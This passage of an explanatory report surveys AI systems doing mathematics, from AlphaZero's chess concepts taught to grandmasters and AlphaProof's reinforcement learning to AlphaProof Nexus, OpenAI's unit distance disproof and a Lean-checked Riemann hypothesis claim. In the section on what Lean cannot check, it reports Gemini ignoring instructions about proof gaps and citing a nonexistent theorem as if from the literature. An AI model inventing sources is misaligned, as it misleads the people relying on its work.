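Many directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. For the first, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if the network's activity in AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than its activity in human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving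 fewer than 2 in 100.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

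| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and did not change on 3. If studying had made no difference, at least 8 of the 10 scores that changed would still have risen about 5% of the time.

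The study had no control group, so the improvement may have little to do with the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player may start looking for stranger moves. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. They did include a control when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones. Schut and colleagues call the grandmaster experiment a proof of concept.

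In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but Schut and colleagues consider the combination new, and the grandmasters described some of the ideas as new or unnatural.

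This is some of the best evidence that learning from checked outcomes can produce ideas that people lack, although they seem to be new combinations of old ones. The evidence comes from a network that was trained on no human text and played chess, which has clear rules and allows unlimited practice. To try the same approach in mathematics, researchers had to find substitutes for both.

### AlphaProof's substitute for a game

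Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game for one player. A position is a list of what the prover knows and what it still has to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the list. To prove that some prime number is larger than n, for example, one tactic might introduce p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean checks the tactic and shows what remains, which is to prove that p is larger than n. (If it were not, p would divide both n! and n! + 1, which is impossible.)

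AlphaProof's network is a language model with 3 billion parameters. It first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Given a position, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Unlike the legal moves in a chess position, the possible tactics are unlimited, so the search samples a few from the network, discards those that Lean rejects, and samples more at the most promising positions.

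A proof may also split into several parts, and the prover has to complete all of them. AlphaProof scores the position by its longest part. If one part needs 3 more steps and another needs 10, the position counts as 10 steps from the end, not 13. This encourages the network to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The search also prioritizes the unproved part that looks hardest, because the proof fails without it.

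The harder problem was finding the vast number of separate statements that AlphaProof needed to practise proving. Self-play in chess generates endless variety from a single starting position, but mathematics has no such position. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, usually translating each problem in many different ways.

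Many of the translations were wrong. Before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems at the first attempt. But AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can practise even on a statement that a mistranslation has made false.

A scheduling program plays roughly the role of a well-matched opponent. It favours statements that AlphaProof has not yet tried or solves only some of the time, and lowers the priority of those it always proves or never solves. After a failure, it allows more search on the next attempt at the same statement. When an attempt succeeds, the network learns to imitate the tactics in the finished proof or disproof. The network learns nothing from failed attempts, just as a model in ordinary RLVR learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, but the search can put together a proof that the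 network would almost never write in one go.

### Whether training extended AlphaProof's reach

AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI processors (TPUs) for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues saved versions of AlphaProof at different stages and compared how many past International Mathematical Olympiad problems each could solve with a given amount of search. The final version solved about 30% with only 300 search steps. Earlier versions could not match this even with far more search.

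The less trained versions of AlphaProof did not catch up when they had more attempts, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. One possible reason is that AlphaProof trained for about a million steps on 80 million statements, far longer than the models in Yue and colleagues' own runs. Another is that its search could find proofs to learn from that plain sampling would have missed.

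The comparison does not show that earlier versions could not suggest the necessary steps. Training improved both the suggestions and the estimates that guide the search, so an early version may have suggested the right tactic but failed to follow it up. AlphaProof had also seen very little Lean before reinforcement learning, because its developers removed all Lean code from the pretraining text, so it had more to gain from practice than a model that has already read thousands of solutions to AIME problems.

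### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof's Olympiad result in July of that year, more than a year before it published the method. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42, which was in the silver medal range and one point short of gold.

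AlphaProof worked under different conditions from the contestants. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini supplied 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof began by disproving as many as it could. On two of the three problems it solved, it eliminated at least 98% of the wrong candidates in searches of ten minutes each. Each of its three proofs then took two to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

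AlphaProof spent most of that time on test-time training. Unlike TTT-Discover, it trains a copy of itself on variants of the target problem as well as the target. Gemini writes simpler versions, generalisations, possible intermediate results and similar problems, then writes variants of those, until there are hundreds of thousands. The copy can learn from the variants it proves before it is able to prove the target.

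The table shows the percentage of problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation per problem. The Olympiad set contains 258 past problems, and the Putnam set contains 189 from a competition for university students.

| Method | Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
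| Test-time training | 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Hubert and colleagues say that test-time training often solves problems that more search would not. The results in the table don't establish this, because the longest test-time training used 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search. Extending search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. If search kept gaining the same number of points for each tenfold increase in computation, 500 TPU days of search would solve about 56% of the Olympiad problems and 53% of the Putnam problems, not far below the results of test-time training. Search may well bring diminishing returns at that scale, in which case the benefit of training is larger than this estimate suggests. Running search with the same amount of computation as training would show how large the benefit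 is.

People had already solved all of these problems. Hubert and colleagues say that competition problems rely on a "known fixed library of mathematical concepts", whereas research also requires adding new concepts to it. AlphaProof is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning on checked proofs can extend what a model can prove, but its competition results added nothing to what mathematicians knew.

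### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results of trying a system called AlphaProof Nexus on open problems. A general language model controls the system and uses AlphaProof as a tool.

The general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a proof sketch, which is a Lean file that may contain gaps. Lean checks the rest of the file, and AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps with a short search and no test-time training. If AlphaProof fails, Gemini revises the sketch.

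The full version of the system also maintains a population of sketches, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Evolutionary search requires a way to score candidates, but an unfinished proof has no score of its own. A smaller Gemini model therefore compares the sketches seven at a time and ranks them by how promising they look. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and builds mostly on the highest-rated sketches.

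Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions asked by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, which were all the ones that the Formal Conjectures project had translated into Lean at the time. It solved nine, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per success, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. Two of the solved questions had been open for 56 years. The nine results belong to seven numbered problems, since two of these have two parts each, and two of the nine are variants of the main question. They do not include the Erdős unit distance problem.

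The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had translated these into Lean, so the system first had to prove that each translated definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. People then checked that the conjecture was correctly translated and previously unproved. In other work, the full version settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years.

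#### How one of the proofs works

One of the nine results is on Erdős problem 125, which asks how many numbers are the sum of a member of set A and a member of set B. Set A contains the numbers whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1, so it begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9. Set B is defined the same way in base 4 and begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. Every number up to 61 is such a sum, but 62 and 63 are not.

The gap appears because 81, a power of 3, and 64, a power of 4, are fairly close together. The largest member of A below 81 is 40, and the largest member of B below 64 is 21, so sums that use only these smaller members stop at 61. When a power of 3 and a power of 4 are both very close to a large number N, the largest member of A below them is about N/2 and the largest member of B is about N/3. The sums then stop at about 5N/6, which leaves a gap of about N/6.

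The proof shows that such near-coincidences keep recurring and that together they make the sums ever scarcer. The sums therefore have lower density zero, which means that for any positive share, however small, there are arbitrarily large N for which the sums make up less than that share of the numbers up to N. This question had been open since 1996.

In an example run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, Gemini proposed that the density was zero and outlined a proof. AlphaProof filled in the easy parts but failed on the main step. Gemini then divided that step into smaller ones, including the existence of the close powers and the gaps they cause, and AlphaProof proved them all.

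The other proofs also combine established methods, such as the Chinese remainder theorem, greedy colouring and careful estimates. The results were new to mathematicians, but nothing in the descriptions suggests a new concept. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that most Erdős problems and problems that require extensive new theory remain out of reach.

#### What Lean cannot check

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Problem 125 originally referred only to "density", which can mean several things. The system first solved it under one reading. Tsoukalas and colleagues then changed the statement to specify lower density, and the system solved that version too.

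The failed attempts show why the checking was necessary. Gemini often left a single gap that restated the whole difficulty of the problem, even when instructed not to. In other sketches, it filled the gap with a nonexistent theorem that it claimed was in the literature.

### The basic agent

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler versions of the system on the nine solved problems. The simplest, a basic agent, had neither AlphaProof nor the population of sketches. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a proof, Lean reports the errors, and Gemini tries again. When a session ends without a proof, Gemini adds a note on what it has learned, and a new session begins from there. The basic agent solved all nine problems.

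The basic agent was also about twice as cost-efficient as the full version on most of the problems. On the two hardest, problem 125 and a variant of problem 138, the full version cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic agent. Tsoukalas and colleagues had chosen the full version because, when they were planning the project, simple agents did poorly on competition problems. They were surprised by the basic agent's success.

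Another version gave the basic agent access to AlphaProof and nothing else, which is the most direct test of the specialised prover. Tsoukalas and colleagues show detailed results for six of the problems, and AlphaProof made little difference on four of them and reduced the cost on the other two, including problem 125. On its own, AlphaProof solved none of the nine, although this test also used only its ordinary search. Nobody has reported whether test-time training would have changed that.

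These comparisons cover only problems the full version had already solved. The basic agent had 100 attempts at each, and nobody ran it on the other 344, so its success rate on the whole set could be higher or lower than 2.5%. The result shows that specialised training was not necessary for any of these nine proofs.

Later work has continued in the same direction. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures from the encyclopedia, uses agents that are considerably simpler than the full version of Nexus. These agents have a command line, a text editor, a display of the remaining budget, Lean and standard mathematical software. Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus project's mathematicians works, describes the strongest current systems as agents built around general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro.

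Reinforcement learning may still matter, because the training may have moved from the specialised prover into the general model. Google has not said how much practice on formal proofs Gemini 3.1 Pro got during its own reinforcement learning. The basic agent solved none of the problems when it used either of two smaller Gemini models, so feedback from Lean was not enough by itself. Those models differ from Gemini 3.1 Pro in both size and training, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

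## The unit distance counterexample and the open problems solved in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's favourite problems. In *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI (2026) called this the first time that AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, along with nine separate opinions on what the result means.

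### How many pairs can be one unit apart

The planar unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs. If the square is tilted into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles, one diagonal also has length 1, which gives five pairs, the most possible with four points.

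A straight row of n points has n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a large square grid of n points has about 2n. Erdős got more pairs by choosing a longer distance that occurs more often in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1. A point well inside the original grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but eight at distance √5, each reached by moving two places along one axis and one along the other. Multiplying the squared distance by another suitable prime doubles the number of neighbours.

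| Primes used | Squared distance | Neighbours at that distance | Neighbours as a power of the squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 1.29 |
| 5, 13 | 65 | 16 | 0.66 |
| 5, 13, 17 | 1,105 | 32 | 0.49 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29 | 32,045 | 64 | 0.40 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 | 1,185,665 | 128 | 0.35 |

The grid must have more points than the squared distance, or nearly every step of that length would leave the grid. The last column therefore shows roughly what power of n the number of neighbours can reach. The number of neighbours keeps growing, but the power falls slowly towards zero.

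Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement can avoid this decline, meaning that the largest possible number of unit distances among n points is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper bound, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof.

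The original proof gives no value for δ, and the version by Alon and colleagues gives about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin, a coauthor of that version, raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). His bound exceeds what Erdős's grid achieves for large enough sets, but by a rough estimate this happens only when the number of points has more than 10^20 digits. The counterexample is therefore about growth, and any set from it that beats the grid would be too large to draw.

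### Replacing the grid

The doubling in the table comes from factoring. A step of a places across and b up corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and its squared length is (a + bi)(a − bi). When a and b are whole numbers, mathematicians call a + bi a Gaussian integer. Among these numbers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a step of squared length 65, and different choices give different steps:

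(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Each extra prime adds another choice between two factors. But the primes get larger, so the steps get longer and the grid has to grow to hold them.

The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and changes the number field, a number system that extends the fractions by adding roots of polynomials. The degree of a field measures how much it adds. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, so there are 2^f ways to choose one factor from each pair. A field of higher degree therefore gives more choices without needing a larger prime.

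The number of points also grows exponentially with f, which produces the fixed δ. Suppose that the set has A^f points, each with B^f neighbours at distance 1. The number of neighbours is then

n^(log B / log A)

and this power stays the same however large f becomes. If A were 10^20 and B were 2, it would be about 0.015.

To get points in the plane, the proof treats the field's whole numbers as a lattice (a regular grid) in a 2f-dimensional space made up of f planes. It takes the lattice points inside a bounded window and projects them onto one of the planes. A step of length 1 in that plane could still be very long in the others and lead far outside the window. The model avoided this by using CM fields, where a number that has length 1 in one plane has length 1 in all of them.

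Another difficulty is that a choice of factors does not always correspond to a number in the field. The choices fall into a finite number of classes, and this number is called the class number. At least one class must contain at least the average number of choices, and comparing the choices within that class gives numbers in the field of length 1. This divides the guaranteed number of choices by the class number, so the construction fails if the class number grows too fast.

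Algebraic number theorists already knew of fields that avoid this. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that some towers of number fields never end. The degrees of the fields in these towers keep rising, but their discriminants, which limit their class numbers, grow only exponentially with the degree. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had also shown how to make chosen primes split completely at every level of such a tower.

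The model's version was more complicated than necessary because it used many primes, whose number had to be balanced carefully against the discriminant. After reading it, Sawin realised that high powers of a single prime would provide enough choices. For his own bound, he replaced the class number with a smaller quantity and relaxed the requirement that primes split completely, which made good towers easier to find. Sawin says his result is still far from optimised, and his δ is about a twenty-fourth of what the upper bound allows. By June, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) had continued the search for better values.

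### Why nobody had found it

The obvious generalisation is to replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of one other number field and let the set of points grow. Sawin explains in the companion paper that this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks. Anyone who tried it would therefore have seen no sign that changing the field matters, and no reason to try a sequence of fields.

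Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, had looked for a counterexample using many fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had thought of increasing the degree, which he calls "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails, partly because so many settings, such as the size of the primes and of the window, have to be right together.

Most people who worked on the problem were not looking for a counterexample. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, points out that to find a counterexample, a mathematician would have needed to doubt Erdős's repeated prediction, believe that other number fields were worth a long effort, and know enough class field theory (the part of number theory that supplies the towers) to complete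 the argument. Few discrete geometers know that much class field theory.

The model apparently had no such attachment to the conjecture. Arul Shankar, another of the number theorists, read its chain of thought and found that the model spent most of its effort trying to construct a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

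### Known tools and a new use for them

Most of the ingredients of the model's argument had been used before. Jordan Ellenberg, who later worked on FunSearch, and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes to study number fields. Others had used infinite towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Those problems already involve many dimensions, so a high-dimensional lattice is a natural thing to try, but it is not an obvious choice for a problem about points in the plane. Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a new ingredient.

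Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance counterexample, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample and then to generalise the known construction. Sawin suggested adding a hint to let the degree of the fields increase while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the complete list is fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about how few different distances n points can have. He was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, since a proof would probably have required a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation".

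Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, calls it "quite clever and natural" and the first autonomous AI result that he finds exciting in itself. He compares it to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, both short, clever arguments that settled well-known problems. Mathematicians generally credit Dvir and Huang with new ideas even though they used existing tools. By that standard, OpenAI's model also deserves some credit for a new idea.

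Shankar goes further, saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood is more cautious. She believes the experts on the companion paper would have found a counterexample if somebody had gathered them a month earlier to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they did studying the proof. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to do so. Her hypothetical group also starts with Gowers's first hint, which was valuable because almost everyone believed the conjecture.

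These judgements are closer than they sound. Nobody claims that the model invented a theory or a mathematical object, or that the proof was routine. Mathematicians had already described each of the main tools and used towers of growing degree for similar purposes, so applying the towers to a planar problem was a new combination of known ideas rather than a new concept. The combination was less obvious than most of AlphaEvolve's discoveries.

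Later work is further evidence that mathematicians learned something from the proof. Within about a week, people had adapted the technique to the sum-product conjecture, which concerns whether a set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. But Sawin found serious obstacles to using the method on the problem that Guth and Katz studied or on unit distances in three dimensions. Bloom gives only "a moderated yes" to the question of whether people now understand discrete geometry better, because the proof contains no new geometric tools.

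### Successes and the number of attempts

OpenAI found the proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement does not give the size of the collection or the number of failures. Wood warns that the result does not reflect all the times AI has produced an incorrect proof.

Erdős problems are convenient for this kind of testing. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős posed thousands of questions, and AI's greatest mathematical successes have come from answering them. Bloom's website lists them with references. Litt observes that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists and solving some of the problems. A system that works this way can produce results even with a low success rate, and it will find any short solutions that people have overlooked. Some of the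 listed problems are much easier than the unit distance problem, which Bloom named one of his ten favourites in April, partly to correct the impression that Erdős's questions were trivial.

For First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a fixed list of ten research questions whose solutions they had found but not published. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the company first thought that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, then six. Mathematicians later found possible gaps in one of the six. The organisers had obtained proofs of all ten from publicly available systems, but only two were correct. These were not new results, since the organisers already had the answers, and experts worked alongside OpenAI's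 model.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of open conjectures written in Lean. The model must prove each conjecture or its negation, and Lean checks the proof, which removes doubts about the marking. Epoch's run solved 2 of 68 problems (3%) within a fixed budget. This is close to the 2.5% that AlphaProof Nexus achieved on a different selection of problems, but with only two successes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

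Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the unit distance proof as an example. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later formal version needed 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalised. A model could therefore solve a problem completely and score nothing.

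In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company put the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without solving. The $2,000 covers only the successes, so the total cost, including failed attempts, is unknown.

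Some of the August results were also less original than they first appeared. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, but later changed that wording.

### 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems

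On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection from an unnamed internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, a figure that TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) also reports.

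Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, which is not a success rate because a family may not correspond to exactly one problem and some of the proofs may be wrong. The model may also have solved problems that are missing from the collection, since IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts contain only the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would be worse, because it would count alternative proofs of the same result as separate successes.

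It is also unclear how the problems were chosen. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had generated them. If so, the selection may be skewed towards questions the model can answer. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

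Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, which is about 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI promises in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtains them.

On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only what readers noticed in a day. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable,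 but he expects some of the proofs that lack a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even when the proofs are sound, experts have to decide which results matter. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

A formal proof may also differ from the paper that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks that the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two separate proofs. People who read the written proof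 to learn how the problem was solved may therefore be studying the wrong argument. Separately, two mathematicians who were working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

OpenAI announced still larger claims on 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It released both of these but withheld a 1,147-page argument that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically consistent, so outsiders could not check that argument.

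### What OpenAI has disclosed about training

OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance proof as a new general-purpose reasoning model. It says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, aim it at this problem, or give it a program for searching through proof strategies. The announcement does not mention reinforcement learning. It links to an abridged chain of thought and reports how often OpenAI's models solve the problem with different amounts of computing.

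The October release adds summaries of the model's reasoning on ten families of results and an estimate that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model.

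Remarks about training are rare and vague. OpenAI's chief scientist said that the First Proof attempts came mostly from "one of the models we're currently training". Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports a September statement that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". This could mean that OpenAI tested a partly trained model, or that the problems were part of the training, which would resemble TTT-Discover on a very large scale.

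OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models since 2024, so the models behind these results were almost certainly trained with some. This doesn't establish how much of that training used checkable rewards, or whether the tasks included proofs. An OpenAI researcher, interviewed by Scientific American about an earlier model that competed in the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, said that the team wanted methods that "don't just work for math", but a general method can still include a great deal of mathematical practice.

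The May and October announcements and the companion paper do not compare the trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot make the comparison because OpenAI has not released the weights. The gain therefore cannot be attributed to RLVR, and the remaining evidence is indirect.

#### Reasons to credit pretraining

The towers, the argument about classes and the method for splitting primes were all in published papers, so the model could have learned them in pretraining. Victor Wang, another of the companion paper's contributors, thinks the chain of thought probably shows the model using Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work. Bloom says few people know both that literature and a problem in discrete geometry, but the model did not need reinforcement learning to learn either.

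Gowers's list of hints also suggests that an earlier model might have found the idea. He points out that an expert can replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities. If the hints totaled ten bits, the chance of guessing them all would be 1 in 1,024, which is within the range that Yue and colleagues tested. Gowers does not estimate the number of bits, and some of the hints were more surprising than their length suggests. But if the list is as short as he thinks, training may have made a rare approach more common rather than creating a new one.

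#### Reasons to credit reinforcement learning

After having the idea, the model still had to carry out the construction, which Tsimerman calls intimidating even for someone who knows how it goes. As in the earlier five-step problem, the success rates of the steps multiply. In a proof of 200 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds about once in 28,500 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds about once in seven or eight. A modest increase in reliability on individual steps, which most studies of RLVR find, could therefore make a long proof feasible.

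A program can compare 28,500 answers to an AIME problem with the stored one using very little compute. No such program existed for the unit distance problem, and its formal proof later took more than a million lines of code. People had to read the model's argument, and they would not have read tens of thousands of wrong ones to find it. If the model could produce the proof only that rarely before reinforcement learning, its success would count in a pass@k test but would have been almost useless for discovery.

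The chain of thought offers some support too. Reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length, drop approaches that fail and return to ones that look promising. DAPO-32B, for example, wrote much longer answers than its base model. Bloom and Tsimerman both credit the success of OpenAI's new model partly to its persistence. But that model may also have been larger than earlier ones, or have had better pretraining data, and either could have made its reasoning more reliable.

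## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed in a four-page note on his website that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's language model. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no written proof. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis.

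Experts could read the argument OpenAI's model used to disprove the unit distance conjecture and recognise the tools in it. As of early December, nobody fully understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This makes the proof a more interesting place to look for a new concept, but it also makes it harder to judge whether the proof contains one.

### Zeros and primes

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s. When the real part of s is greater than 1, its value is the sum

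ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

A standard technique extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2 and so lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane.

The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from its estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard estimate that goes back to Gauss gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many. If a zero has real part β, the error reaches roughly x^β for some values of x. When x is one trillion, x^(1/2) is one million and x^(3/4) is one billion. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any x above 2,657 is less than (√x × log x) / (8π), which is about 550 at one million.

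The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions. These describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, where each number is four more than the last. Many theorems in number theory depend on the generalised version.

### A related result in August

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but the attempt led it to raise the proven minimum share of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, examined the work, and Claude and a third member of staff produced a Lean version. The company also showed the paper to outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston.

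Even a share of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a single exception would make it false. The share is a limit over infinitely many zeros, so it can be 100% even if there are infinitely many exceptions. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, although there are infinitely many perfect squares. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than before, and Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to one. The full proof came three months later.

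### What the Lean check covers

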